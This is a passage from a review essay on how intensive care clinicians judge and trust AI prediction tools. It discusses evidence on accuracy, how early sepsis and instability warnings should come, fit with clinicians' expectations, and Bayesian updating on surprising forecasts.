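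Supporters of the accuracy view could reply that the nurses and physicians saw different evidence. One nurse had noticed flagged patients arriving in the ICU, where staff would see the patients who became seriously ill but not those who were flagged in error and went home. The project team had also given the nurses data on the programme's success, while several physicians were still asking for feedback, including on cases they had missed but the software had correctly flagged. But three of the eight nurses had helped develop the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians, and the physicians had to deal with the phone calls, so the fifteen interviews cannot show which of these differences explains the groups' views.

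The complaint about blood cultures is harder to explain if trust follows accuracy. Physicians order cultures because they already suspect an infection, so the prediction may be correct and still add no information.

### Three kinds of evidence that a tool works

Even clinicians who agree that accuracy matters ask for different evidence of it. Some want published performance figures, some want to see for themselves when the tool is right or wrong, and others want proof that patients do better.

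The heart specialists gave most weight to published performance. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues asked about a planned calculator for predicting survival with a left ventricular assist device, a pump implanted to support a failing heart. They analysed 38 of their 40 interviews: 18 with patients, 14 with physicians and six with nurse coordinators. Both patients and physicians talked about trust mainly in terms of accuracy, and the minimum accuracy physicians wanted ranged from about 70% to 90% or more.

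However, these figures meant different things to different physicians. One apparently meant an AUROC of at least 0.70 to 0.75, and another wanted more than 0.9 for predictions of survival. A third wanted positive and negative predictive values and was not interested in sensitivity or specificity. These physicians could approve different tools, since nearly all the warnings from a model with a good AUROC can still be false, as they were for Koebe and colleagues' blood pressure model.

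They also wanted the figures to come from relevant patients. Some would accept only data on the current type of pump, and one pointed out that records of people who received a pump cannot show what happens to those who do not. In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, a clinician outside intensive care trusted a surgical risk score more because researchers had tested it in other health systems. This caution is sensible, given how much accuracy the sepsis model lost when Do and colleagues moved it to Berlin. Because so many of their patients have cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, the cardiothoracic staff suspected that their hospital-wide sepsis tool confused it with sepsis.

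This is one reason clinicians prefer to check a tool's accuracy themselves. A critical care physician told Barry and colleagues that the team would trust the developers' figures for a little while, then decide after a couple of months whether the tool was that accurate in practice. But being "right a couple of times" is a very easy standard to meet. A tool whose warnings are correct only 31% of the time, like the invented short-horizon tool in the previous section, has about an 87% chance of being right at least twice in its first ten warnings. When a tool predicts survival months ahead, a clinician may see too few outcomes to judge its accuracy, and published figures may be the only practical guide.

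Some clinicians experiment with a tool before they use it on patients. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes Dutch clinicians who entered invented patients to see how the output changed. One would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old. Clinicians can learn how the model behaves this way, but not whether its predictions are accurate.

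In Theilen and colleagues' survey, respondents with some knowledge or experience of clinical AI were less worried that inaccurate results would mislead them. Their odds of agreeing with this concern were 0.4 times those of other respondents. Experience may have reassured them, or people who worried less may have been more willing to try the tools.

Other clinicians want proof of better outcomes. A Dutch clinician wanted AI tools to go through phases of testing, as new drugs do. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 10 of 11 health professionals named validity as a condition for trusting a result, and some interviewees took validity to include proof that patients benefit. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for a planned randomised trial of CONCERN that counts deaths,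 cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the tool and the staff's response, so it could find no benefit from an accurate tool if staff did not know what to do with the warnings.

### Clinicians who asked for something else

In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals who used a deterioration score based on vital signs. Trust in the model hardly came up, although an earlier study of intensive care and emergency clinicians had concentrated on it. The participants wanted the score to support their thinking without replacing it, and to take account of what was normal for the patient. Doctors liked the idea of probabilities, whereas nurses cared more about what to do at each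 score.

One junior doctor described a patient whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) was normally 95. When it dropped to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90, the nurse had to notify the doctor in the middle of the night, although the patient had no symptoms. Supporters of the accuracy view would call this a false alarm and say that a better model would account for the patient's usual pressure. These supporters could add that hospital rules required the Brisbane staff to respond to high scores whether or not they trusted them, which may be why the staff said so little about trust. Blythe and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to critical care.

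The Dutch interviews are more direct evidence against this view. Mingels and colleagues reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, none of them listed as working in intensive care. The experts stressed performance figures and technical settings, while the clinicians mainly wanted to know how to interpret an output, how much weight to give it and what to do next. One expert said that doctors know a higher AUROC is better and that 0.5 is random, but little beyond that. Most of the clinicians felt unable to assess a system themselves and relied on its developers or on their hospital's review bodies. Their trust could therefore follow accuracy only if the developers or review bodies checked it properly. However, the original interviewers asked what information clinicians needed, and people may ask for instructions because they take accuracy for granted.

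The best evidence from intensive care is the cardiothoracic field study. Barry and colleagues spent three days on the unit in November 2023 and interviewed seven nurses, three nurse practitioners or physician assistants, two critical care physicians and two surgeons. The researchers were planning a tool to forecast complications such as kidney injury and stroke, but had no prototype to show. Staff wanted accuracy, but they cared most about "added clinical value", meaning that the forecast had to be right about something the team did not already know, and early enough to be useful. The coordinator who wanted to see a tool be right a couple of times also wanted to see it "out-think me", and asked what staff should do about a warning.

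When asked how confident a forecast should be before it triggers an alert, the staff gave figures from 75% to almost 100%. Applied literally, these thresholds would rule out nearly every warning system described so far, including some whose warnings would justify a quick look at the patient. The staff were probably thinking about interruptions as well as accuracy. All 14 mentioned alarm fatigue, and one nurse estimated that 85% of alarms were false, though someone still had to check each one. If interruptions were part of the concern, a forecast that appeared on a screen without sounding an alarm might be acceptable at a much lower confidence.

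Clinicians who have been told nothing about accuracy can also trust AI more for some patients than for others. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians in Atlanta, 39 of them from ICUs, about hypothetical situations. They found that 75% would trust AI recommendations for stable ward patients, but only 44% for critically ill ICU patients. The clinicians may have guessed that software does worse with very sick patients, which was true of the sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues tested. Or they may have wanted more certainty when a mistake could kill someone.

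### Whether accuracy changes behaviour or only opinion

Almost all this evidence is about what clinicians say, and there are signs that they can act quite differently. Some Duke physicians who did not trust a warning reported still watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner. In Brisbane, a senior nurse described staff who were worried about a patient but did not call the emergency team because the score had not reached the threshold. These staff relied on the score too much, and nothing suggests that they had first made sure it was accurate. Among Theilen and colleagues' respondents, 94.7% were willing to use AI decision support, so many of those who feared inaccurate results must have been willing too.

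Kostick-Quenet and colleagues point out that a heavy workload can make people rely on a machine they do not trust much. They leave open whether clinicians really adjust their trust to a tool's performance, as the clinicians interviewed said they would.

Clinicians may rate a more accurate tool more highly without acting on its warnings more often. Experiments can test whether accuracy also changes behaviour, which interviews cannot. Researchers can vary a tool's accuracy, keep the display, the workload and the hospital's rules the same, and record how often clinicians respond to a warning by going to the bedside, ordering tests or starting treatment. If accuracy changes behaviour, they should do so more often when the tool is more accurate.

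## The dispute over how early a warning should come

Researchers disagree about how early a warning should come for staff to act on it. Some argue that nurses and doctors accept warnings they can check. If so, staff will reject a warning that arrives before the patient shows any sign of illness, and will trust the next one less. Others argue that forecasts are meant to gain time, and that staff will accept an early warning if responding takes little effort, such as watching the patient more closely. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about sepsis, many of them with people who work outside intensive care.

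### The argument from verification

The main support for waiting comes from interviews at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses. Eight of the 20 worked in critical care, and all had used TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, for at least six months. TREWS uses a patient's record to estimate whether sepsis is likely to develop. A doctor who receives an alert confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information arrives.

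The clinicians wanted to compare the model's conclusion with the patient's condition, but were not much bothered that they could not follow its calculations. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," said an emergency physician. Staff had also raised the need to compare the two in early feedback to the developers, who then changed TREWS to send an alert only after an indicator of organ dysfunction appeared, when a nurse or doctor checking the patient would be able to find evidence of a problem.

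Henry and colleagues think this delay probably helped staff to trust the system. Clinicians currently start treatment when they see specific symptoms. A doctor who gets a warning before those symptoms appear cannot distinguish it from a false alarm and may well dismiss it. If the patient becomes ill on someone else's shift, the doctor never learns that the warning was right. Early warnings would then seem false more often than they are, and staff could start to ignore later warnings that they could have checked.

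Some interviewees also worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even where a clinician disagreed, and that patients would receive unnecessary treatment, especially when an alert came before clinicians had recognised any illness.

However, these clinicians were using the delayed version, and nobody compared it with one that sent alerts immediately. Their interviews show that they liked a system with delayed alerts, but don't show that they would have rejected earlier ones. Some said that evidence from clinical trials would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. Others said they would be convinced if they dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. Staff can't have that experience if their hospital holds back every early alert.

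An ICU in Bern has also held back warnings, though for a different reason. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a three-month pilot of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians. The change probably removed warnings that gave staff little information, rather than warnings they could not check, because staff are usually busy with a new patient in that hour anyway.

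Clinicians can also check a forecast when the patient has no new symptoms, if the system shows them the data behind it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AICare, a system that predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year or whether a pregnant woman will give birth early. The 16 participants came from nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics, and included nurses and medical students. None of the cases came from intensive care. No bedside sign can confirm a one-year forecast, but users could click on any point of the patient's risk curve to see the test results behind it, and could look through a list of the factors that contributed most.

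Each participant judged ten real cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary digital summary. Their average confidence in their own judgements was 3.71 out of 5 with AICare and 3.29 without it. A chief physician described her use of AICare as "a process of verification and comparison". Checking could also destroy trust, as when AICare's written summary flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. The same physician said that a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

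Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinicians build trust by checking, but they measured trust only once, after people had used the system. The evidence that trust grew therefore comes from nine interviews. Clinicians also became more confident without a clear gain in accuracy. The eight participants whose accuracy the researchers could compare were correct 72.5% of the time with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking may therefore make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate.

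AICare suggests a less restrictive version of the argument from verification, in which staff need evidence they can inspect, but that evidence doesn't have to be a symptom. They might accept a warning six hours ahead if it came with a worrying trend in the patient's blood tests.

### The argument from lead time

Rolnick and Weissman (2019), in *Early Warning Systems*, argue that sepsis warnings have often disappointed hospitals partly because developers neglected timing. They imagine several tools with the same positive predictive value of 50%, meaning that half of each tool's alerts are correct. One sends its alerts an average of an hour before anyone could recognise sepsis from the available data. Another sends them more than a day after that point, which makes it useless because routine care has already found and treated every case.

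They compare the time of an alert with three other times: when sepsis first becomes recognisable, when clinicians actually recognise it, and the last moment at which an alert could still help staff meet a treatment target. Suppose a hospital wants patients to receive antibiotics within three hours of the first of these times, and staff need half an hour to respond. An alert is then useful for 2.5 hours. Rolnick and Weissman suggest giving full credit to an alert that comes at or before the start of this window, and reducing the credit for later ones:

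credit = (end of window − time of alert) ÷ length of window

An alert one hour into the window would score 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6, and one after the window would score zero. By this measure, waiting for organ dysfunction may lose some of a forecast's value. They accept that earlier alerts are right less often and that staff must assess more patients for each real case. They want hospital leaders, clinicians and data scientists to decide together how much extra work the added time is worth.

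That trade is easier to accept when the response takes little effort. As the earlier action thresholds showed, a quick look at the patient can be worthwhile at a much lower probability than treatment. Some clinicians say they would welcome early warnings. For *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), including Weissman, interviewed six nurses, five physicians and four nurse practitioners or physician assistants at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. Most participants worked on ordinary wards, and they discussed a hypothetical tool after working through two invented cases. Many thought staff could act on a plain statement that a patient had an "80% chance of developing septic shock in the next 24 hours". The responses they had in mind included more frequent monitoring and repeat tests, but also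 antibiotics.

Real warnings are often far less certain than that. In Dutta and colleagues' test, only about 11% were right. Silvestri and colleagues did not establish whether their participants would act on "an 11% chance". The participants did not agree on a threshold. One physician said that a risk of death in hospital above 30% might make them more likely to start antibiotics. All the participants had less than ten years' hospital experience, so more senior staff might answer differently.

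The evidence from intensive care concerns which benefits clinicians value. Holder, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *A Delphi Process to Identify Relevant Outcomes*, asked ten critical care physicians and three nurses about the Hemodynamic Stability Index, which uses 33 routine variables to predict whether a patient will need treatment for unstable circulation in an hour's time. In a Delphi study, experts rate a list of items over several rounds, seeing the group's earlier ratings before each new round. An item passed if at least 65% of the panel rated it relevant.

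| Possible benefit of the index | Panellists who rated it relevant |
|---|---|
| Staff recognise instability sooner | 13 of 13 |
| A nurse assesses or treats the patient sooner | 11 of 13 |
| Nurses can plan their workload better | 9 of 13 |
| Physicians can plan their time better at handover | 7 of 13 (did not pass) |

One panellist explained the last result by saying that physicians were already good at summarising patients in a few key points. Holder and colleagues suggest that a nurse with early notice could watch the patient more closely, prepare a treatment or call a doctor. Supporters of early warnings have similar uses in mind, but the panel was rating benefits, and nobody asked its members whether they would respond to a warning about a patient who looked well. Philips, which makes patient monitors, recruited the panel, and Philips staff drew up most of the list. The item on nurses'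 workload passed only in the second round, after panellists had seen the group's ratings.

An hour's notice may also be too short for planning nurses' work, since a unit usually assigns its nurses for a whole shift. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* proposes counting a cardiac arrest alarm as useful if it comes within the length of an ICU nurse's shift, for example 12 hours, before the arrest. That window would suit workload planning better, but the patient may show nothing unusual for much of it.

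### What staff have to do after a warning

The two sides disagree partly because they have different responses in mind. A doctor who confirms a TREWS alert is making a diagnosis that leads to treatment, so it is reasonable to want a sign of illness first. Supporters of early warnings often have closer observation in mind, which requires much less certainty. Both sides could, without contradicting themselves, accept a system that alerted nurses to watch a patient at noon and prompted a doctor to consider antibiotics only when a sign of illness appeared at four.

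The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals tried both kinds of sepsis alert. The first detected signs that were already present, and staff thought it largely redundant. Staff liked the later predictive alert even less, and it led to fewer changes in care, according to *Tempo* (2025), a paper about software for designing prediction models. The paper quotes two possible reasons, that patients were stable when the alert came and that nobody had established what staff should do next. The first reason supports the argument from verification, and the second supports the idea that an early warning needs a clear and modest response.

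The survey of that predictive alert does not clearly support either side. Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, found that within six hours, 42% of nurses but only 16% of prescribers (the doctors and others who order treatment) thought the alert was helpful. An earlier report of the survey, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, gives slightly different figures and adds that prescribers' approval rose from 13% to 33% by 48 hours. They may have changed their minds as the illness became easier to see, but only 30 of the 83 prescribers answered the second survey. When the alert arrived, 67% of prescribers already thought the patient had sepsis, so a lack of signs cannot fully explain why so few found it helpful.

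A nurse at Duke told Sandhu and colleagues that emergency physicians would not treat patients whose vital signs were stable, even though "we're trying to catch it before it's unstable". But the nurses were often uncomfortable with early warnings too. They sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before phoning a physician, which used up some of the warning time.

Staff elsewhere have been more receptive. *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* reports a survey about COMPOSER, which two emergency departments use to predict sepsis before its signs are clear. Of 114 responses, 77% were positive or neutral about the alert's usefulness. This is evidence that staff will not always reject such warnings, although a neutral answer is weak support for the alert.

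### Whether the warning comes before staff notice the problem

A warning can come long before an event and still be too late to tell staff anything. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) separates the lead time before the event from the lead time before clinicians recognise the problem. The two are related as follows:

lead time before the event = lead time before recognition + time from recognition to the event

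Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders blood cultures, the order triggers a software alert at 11:00, and the patient goes into shock at 17:00. The alert has a lead time of six hours before shock, but it comes an hour after the doctor suspected sepsis. The Duke physician whose orders for blood cultures always seemed to bring a phone call was complaining about much the same thing. A developer could truthfully advertise six hours' notice even if the tool only ever alerted doctors who already suspected sepsis.

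Staff may complain about late warnings almost as often as baseless ones. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that 67 of 80 trainee doctors found a hospital's sepsis alert, or the treatment adviser that came with it, unhelpful. Of those 67, 74.6% said the tools often flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 68.7% said the alert was redundant because staff had already ordered treatment.

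If staff need a sign to check, the best time for a warning is after the sign appears but before anyone has understood it. The Duke physicians said this timing was hard to get right, because a useful call had to come after they had examined the patient but before they had diagnosed sepsis. In an ICU, where nurses watch patients closely, that interval could be very short for an obvious change such as falling blood pressure. It may be longer for a slow change spread over several test results, and a forecast that listed those results would give staff both time and something to check.

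### Who bears the cost of a false warning

The burden of early warnings depends on how many patients staff must check unnecessarily. *External validation of a machine learning model to predict hemodynamic instability* tested the Hemodynamic Stability Index on 15,967 ICU stays, including 3,053 in which staff treated unstable circulation. The index identified 72% of these cases an hour before treatment, but under 60% when predicting more than six hours ahead. Its false alarm rate stayed at around 30% throughout. If that means it flagged 30% of the stays without such treatment, there would be about 3,900 false warnings and 2,200 correct ones at the one-hour mark, or nearly two unnecessary checks for each patient who needed treatment.

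Nurses would do most of that checking. A doctor can easily order closer observation, but it takes a nurse away from other patients. One nurse told Silvestri and colleagues that an earlier sepsis alert required a call to the charge nurse, an immediate bedside visit from a member of the medical team and a joint plan. Another thought alerts would be more useful to prescribers, who may never see the patient during a night shift.

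Nurses at Duke reported that some physicians feared a lawsuit if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. A doctor who cannot verify an early warning may feel pressure to give antibiotics for self-protection, which puts the patient at risk of side effects. A hospital could reduce this pressure by stating that doctors are expected to respond with observation, but only if its managers and lawyers still consider that adequate when the patient later becomes ill.

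### The evidence that would decide between them

For each of the 46 ICUGuardian warnings described earlier, Yang and colleagues showed three ICU physicians the patient's record as it stood when the software gave its warning and when staff later started treatment. Without knowing which was which, the physicians rated how appropriate a warning would be at each time. They judged 82.6% of the software's times acceptable, so ICU physicians can find a warning hours before treatment reasonable. But staff eventually started treatment in all 46 cases, so the physicians were not judging false alarms. They also did not have to leave another patient to respond.

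A fairer test would vary whether a sign is present separately from the response staff have to make. Every warning would need to show the same probability, or staff might be responding to the number. The two arguments would then predict different behaviour in only one of four situations.

| | Staff should watch more closely | Staff should start treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a sign that staff can check | Both arguments: most staff respond | Both arguments: most staff respond |
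| The patient has no such sign | Verification: few respond. Lead time: most respond | Both arguments: few respond |

Simulated patients would be enough for this comparison, but not for testing whether unverifiable warnings reduce trust over months of real work. To test that, a hospital could use a system like TREWS and randomly assign units to receive each warning either at once, with an instruction to watch the patient, or only when a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. Researchers would record how often nurses went to the bedside, how much sooner staff recognised sepsis, how many patients received unnecessary antibiotics and how much time the checks took.

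They would also need to compare how the two groups responded, months later, to warnings that staff could verify. If the units with early warnings had begun to ignore verifiable warnings too, the developers of TREWS would have been right to delay theirs. If those units still responded as often as the others and recognised sepsis sooner, delaying warnings would be slowing recognition without increasing trust.

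## The view that a forecast is accepted when it fits what the clinician expects

Clinicians usually have an opinion about a patient before they see a forecast. According to another view of trust, this opinion matters more than the tool's accuracy or the timing of its warnings, so clinicians accept a forecast that fits what they expect and reject or play down one that doesn't. The clinicians who judged CONCERN against their own impression of the patient behaved somewhat like this.

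What a doctor "expects" can be a belief about the patient, such as that her blood pressure will recover without drugs, or a belief about the tool, such as that it follows treatment guidelines or does badly with surgical patients. A doctor who thinks a patient is recovering may still take a warning seriously if they think the tool is good. When a doctor ignores a warning, an observer can't tell which belief was responsible without asking the doctor.

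### Sepsis advice that clinicians disagreed with

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied this view in detail in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They gave 24 intensive care clinicians from an American academic hospital system the records of four real sepsis patients and asked them to think aloud while choosing treatment. The software recommended doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs, so the study tested treatment advice rather than forecasts. The difference matters because later events can show that a forecast was wrong, but nobody could know which treatment was best for these patients.

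The researchers rebuilt a well-known model, the AI Clinician, using the records of 18,143 patients. It sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, picks the combination of doses it estimates will most improve survival. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. The results therefore show how people handle disagreement with such software, but not how often it occurs.

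Each clinician treated one patient without advice. For the other three, they saw a plain recommendation, then one with a chart of the measurements behind it, then one with a ranking of five possible treatments. Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns of behaviour.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan in all 21 decisions |
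| Negotiate | 12 | Often took part of the advice and changed, delayed or refused the rest |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice in three of nine decisions and overrode it in the others |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

The clinicians who ignored the advice mostly decided on a plan first and then criticised the recommendation for differing from it. Disagreeing with the software about a patient could also lower a clinician's opinion of it. One senior physician, looking at a patient whose blood pressure seemed adequate, asked, "So why in the world is the AI asking me to start pressors?" and said they were rapidly losing faith in it.

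The negotiators were more flexible, especially when they were unsure or the patient seemed stable. One would have tried fluid first but was willing to start the drug as advised, calling the choice "a coin toss anyway". Another didn't object to a small dose of noradrenaline but would have given fluid and waited a couple of hours first.

The clinicians chose exactly the recommended combination in 42% of decisions with advice and 33% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The charts made them rate the advice as more useful but didn't make them follow it more often.

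However, the advice may have influenced clinicians more than those figures suggest. Without it, 63% of decisions matched the choice of most senior physicians in the study, compared with 50% when it was displayed, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Clinicians shown the advice departed from that majority choice in 36 decisions, but they fully adopted the recommendation in only six of these. Some may have moved only part of the way from the usual treatment to the recommended one. Recording only whether the final decision matched the advice would miss such a shift, whereas another measure, weight of advice, records how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice.

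Some of the resistance was sensible. Because of the way the model grouped doses, it could recommend as little as 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want bedside tests, such as raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. One said they would use such a test to settle a disagreement with the software. Clinicians might therefore check unexpected advice more often in a real ICU than they did in the study, where they had no patient to examine.

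Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, similarly found that participants in a pilot study of the AI Clinician at three London hospitals preferred suggestions that matched their own view. They interviewed nine clinicians and nurses according to the paper's summary, or eight according to its account of the method, about one patient with sepsis at four, seven and ten hours into treatment. A senior nurse couldn't understand why the software would continue a small dose of a blood-pressure drug after the pressure had reached its target.

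A first-year doctor in London would follow the software on a night shift only if its advice was "concordant and sensible", and would still prefer a colleague's opinion. By contrast, a physician who used CONCERN expected to rely on it more at night. The two doctors had different tools in mind, and it is probably easier to check on a patient because of a coloured circle than to let software choose a dose.

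A clinician can follow part of a treatment recommendation, for example by giving the fluid but not the drug. The nearest equivalent for a forecast is probably to become somewhat more worried and check the patient sooner. If so, many clinicians who appear to reject a surprising forecast may be giving it some weight.

### Displays that match how clinicians think

The way a forecast is displayed can also make it seem familiar. *Explainable AI visualisations for ICU intubation risk*, a trade-press article, describes a study by Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) of a model that predicts whether an ICU patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. The researchers recruited 206 clinicians online and showed them three kinds of chart explaining the forecast. About 55% preferred a heatmap that combined the patient's hourly readings with each reading's contribution to the estimated risk.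 The heatmap also received the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use.

Xian and colleagues think clinicians liked the heatmap because it matched their mental models of how a patient gets worse over several hours. But participants understood it least well, answering 76% of questions about it correctly, compared with 92% and 90% for the other two charts. A familiar display may therefore make clinicians feel that they understand a forecast better than they do. The study did not measure whether clinicians would accept a forecast that contradicted their own opinion.

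### The forecasts clinicians make themselves

Whether clinicians are right to prefer their own expectations depends on how accurate those expectations are. Their predictions of death during the ICU stay can be very accurate. In *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians and impact of ICU experience*, Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022) asked physicians and nurses in Ghent to predict this outcome for 162 surgical patients. The AUROC was 0.90 for physicians and 0.85 for nurses, a difference that was not statistically significant.

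Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*, asked physicians and nurses at a Shanghai ICU to predict, within a day of admission, whether each of 312 patients would be alive on day 28. Physicians were correct 90.1% of the time and nurses 64.4%.

The percentage of correct predictions can overstate forecasters' skill. *Doctors and nurses subjective predictions of 6-month outcome* reports that 68% of 324 predictions about patients with bleeding in the brain were correct. But 35 of the 52 patients (67%) had a poor outcome, so predicting a poor outcome for every patient would have been about as accurate.

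A more informative test comes from five ICUs in Philadelphia, where 47 physicians and 128 nurses made predictions in 2013 and 2014 about 303 patients who had already needed days of life support. For death within six months, the AUROC was 0.76 for physicians and 0.69 for nurses. Physicians scored 0.67 for death in hospital, so their forecasts were not always worse at the longer horizon. Their lowest score was 0.61, for whether survivors would think clearly, and nurses did no better than chance on that question.

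Physicians predicted survival or death at six months more accurately when they were confident, which was the case for about 40% of their predictions. The AUROC was 0.90 for these predictions and 0.70 for the rest. Based on the published figures, about 94% of their confident predictions of death and 92% of their confident predictions of survival were correct, though some predictions of death may have been self-fulfilling. Even so, it seems reasonable for doctors to give a tool less weight when they are confident and more when they are unsure. The three "consider" clinicians in the sepsis study did roughly this.

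*The simple observational critical care studies* collected estimates from students, nurses and physicians within three hours of ICU admission. When more of them expected a patient to die, the patient was more likely to die and the estimates were more accurate. In Philadelphia, adding clinicians' predictions to a statistical model improved its forecasts of death. The clinicians evidently knew things that the model's data did not include, which is a good reason to take their disagreement with a tool seriously.

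Clinicians also make some forecasts badly. Wei, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, examined the discharge dates that staff predicted across four Oxford hospitals, not just in intensive care. Staff recorded predictions for only 3% to 5% of admissions and rarely predicted far ahead. The median prediction was for discharge 1.5 days after a planned admission and 2.6 days after an emergency one. For emergency patients, only about a fifth of the predictions were correct to the day, and more than half were too early.

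Wei and colleagues then compared these predictions with a model's estimates of how much longer each patient would stay. The shares of emergency patients who were placed in the correct range were as follows.

| Actual remaining stay | Clinicians correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 days | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| 3–6 days | 56.0% | 28.8% |
| 7–14 days | 13.6% | 35.8% |
| More than 14 days | 2.2% | 36.7% |

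Overall, the model was only slightly better than staff, at 44.2% against 40.2%. But staff who accepted its forecast only when they agreed with it would have lost most of its benefit for long-stay patients, whose remaining time in hospital they nearly always underestimated. The comparison may somewhat overstate the model's advantage, since its data included diagnosis codes that hospitals recorded at discharge.

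### What doctors expect from a tool they have not used

Doctors form expectations about a tool before they see any of its forecasts. *Intensive Care Unit Physicians' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, the Dutch survey mentioned earlier, was about Pacmed Critical. Although 86% of the physicians believed AI decision support could add value in intensive care, only 41% agreed that AI understood their work well enough to support them. Senior intensivists were less convinced on both points.

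Some of the Amsterdam physicians had helped develop or test the software, but none of the Leiden physicians had. The Amsterdam group was slightly more inclined to think the tool could help with discharge decisions, and the Leiden group cared more about seeing which factors lay behind a prediction. Neither group had used it in routine care, so the difference may reflect familiarity with the project more than evidence that the software worked. One survey author worked for Pacmed at the time, and another received royalties from the company on behalf of the Amsterdam hospital.

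The survey also showed that doctors may misjudge which scores are high. It asked what predicted risk of readmission or death within seven days would lead them to postpone a discharge. The median answer was 40% in Leiden and 20% in Amsterdam. Only 5.3% of patients are readmitted or die in that time, but the survey did not tell the doctors this. A prediction of 15% would be nearly three times the average risk, yet the typical Leiden doctor was content to discharge anyone at 20% or below.

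That might be a reasonable decision if beds were short. But a doctor who expects dangerous cases to score 40% may conclude that the tool never detects any, when its scores are accurate and high risks are rare. Telling staff the average risk before they start using the tool would be an easy way to prevent this mistake.

Clinicians' expectations also mattered in the sepsis study. Eight expected the software to follow treatment guidelines, which usually recommend fluid before blood-pressure drugs. Five, mostly experienced, judged it against their own practice. One senior physician suggested that a tool that matched people's own decisions 95% of the time might convince them, because it could then run without waking them. Such a tool would also repeat its user's mistakes.

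Others said they would trust the software if a leading journal published a study showing that it improved outcomes. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that even the negotiators trusted the advice about the same amount whatever kind of patient they were treating. Such uniform trust is poorly calibrated when a tool is much more reliable for some patients than for others.

### How a surprising forecast should change both beliefs

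Probability theory can show how much a surprising forecast should change a doctor's mind. In an invented example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 5% chance of septic shock in the next 12 hours, and that a new tool is equally likely to work or not work on this unit. The tool then gives a warning. If it works, it warns about 80% of patients who will go into shock and 10% of those who won't. If it doesn't, it warns about 20% of patients at random. In 10,000 such cases, the doctor should expect the following numbers of warnings.

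| | Shock follows | No shock follows | All warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool works | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| The tool does not work | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 250 | 1,425 | 1,675 |

Shock follows 250 of the 1,675 warnings, so the patient's risk is now 15%. A working tool gave 675 of them, so the chance that the tool works is now 40%. The doctor should become both more worried about the patient and more doubtful about the tool.

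The result is different if the doctor already thought the patient had a 50% chance of going into shock.

| | Patient seemed well | Patient seemed ill |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of shock before the warning | 5% | 50% |
| Risk of shock after the warning | 15% | 77% |
| Chance that the tool works, before the warning | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the tool works, after the warning | 40% | 69% |

A clinician can therefore reasonably trust a tool more when it agrees with a well-founded opinion. Dismissing the surprising warning altogether would still be unreasonable, because the patient's estimated risk has tripled from 5% to 15%. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, 15% justifies a bedside check but not treatment. A doctor certain that the tool worked would estimate the risk at 30%, while one certain that it didn't would leave the estimate at 5%.

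Once a doctor learns what happened to the patient, the chance that the tool works rises to 80% if shock followed and falls to 33% if it didn't. These figures are the same whether the patient had seemed well or ill. Doctors who see outcomes therefore no longer need to judge the tool by whether it matches their own expectations. When they rarely see outcomes, as with many forecasts that look days ahead, they have little other evidence for judging it.

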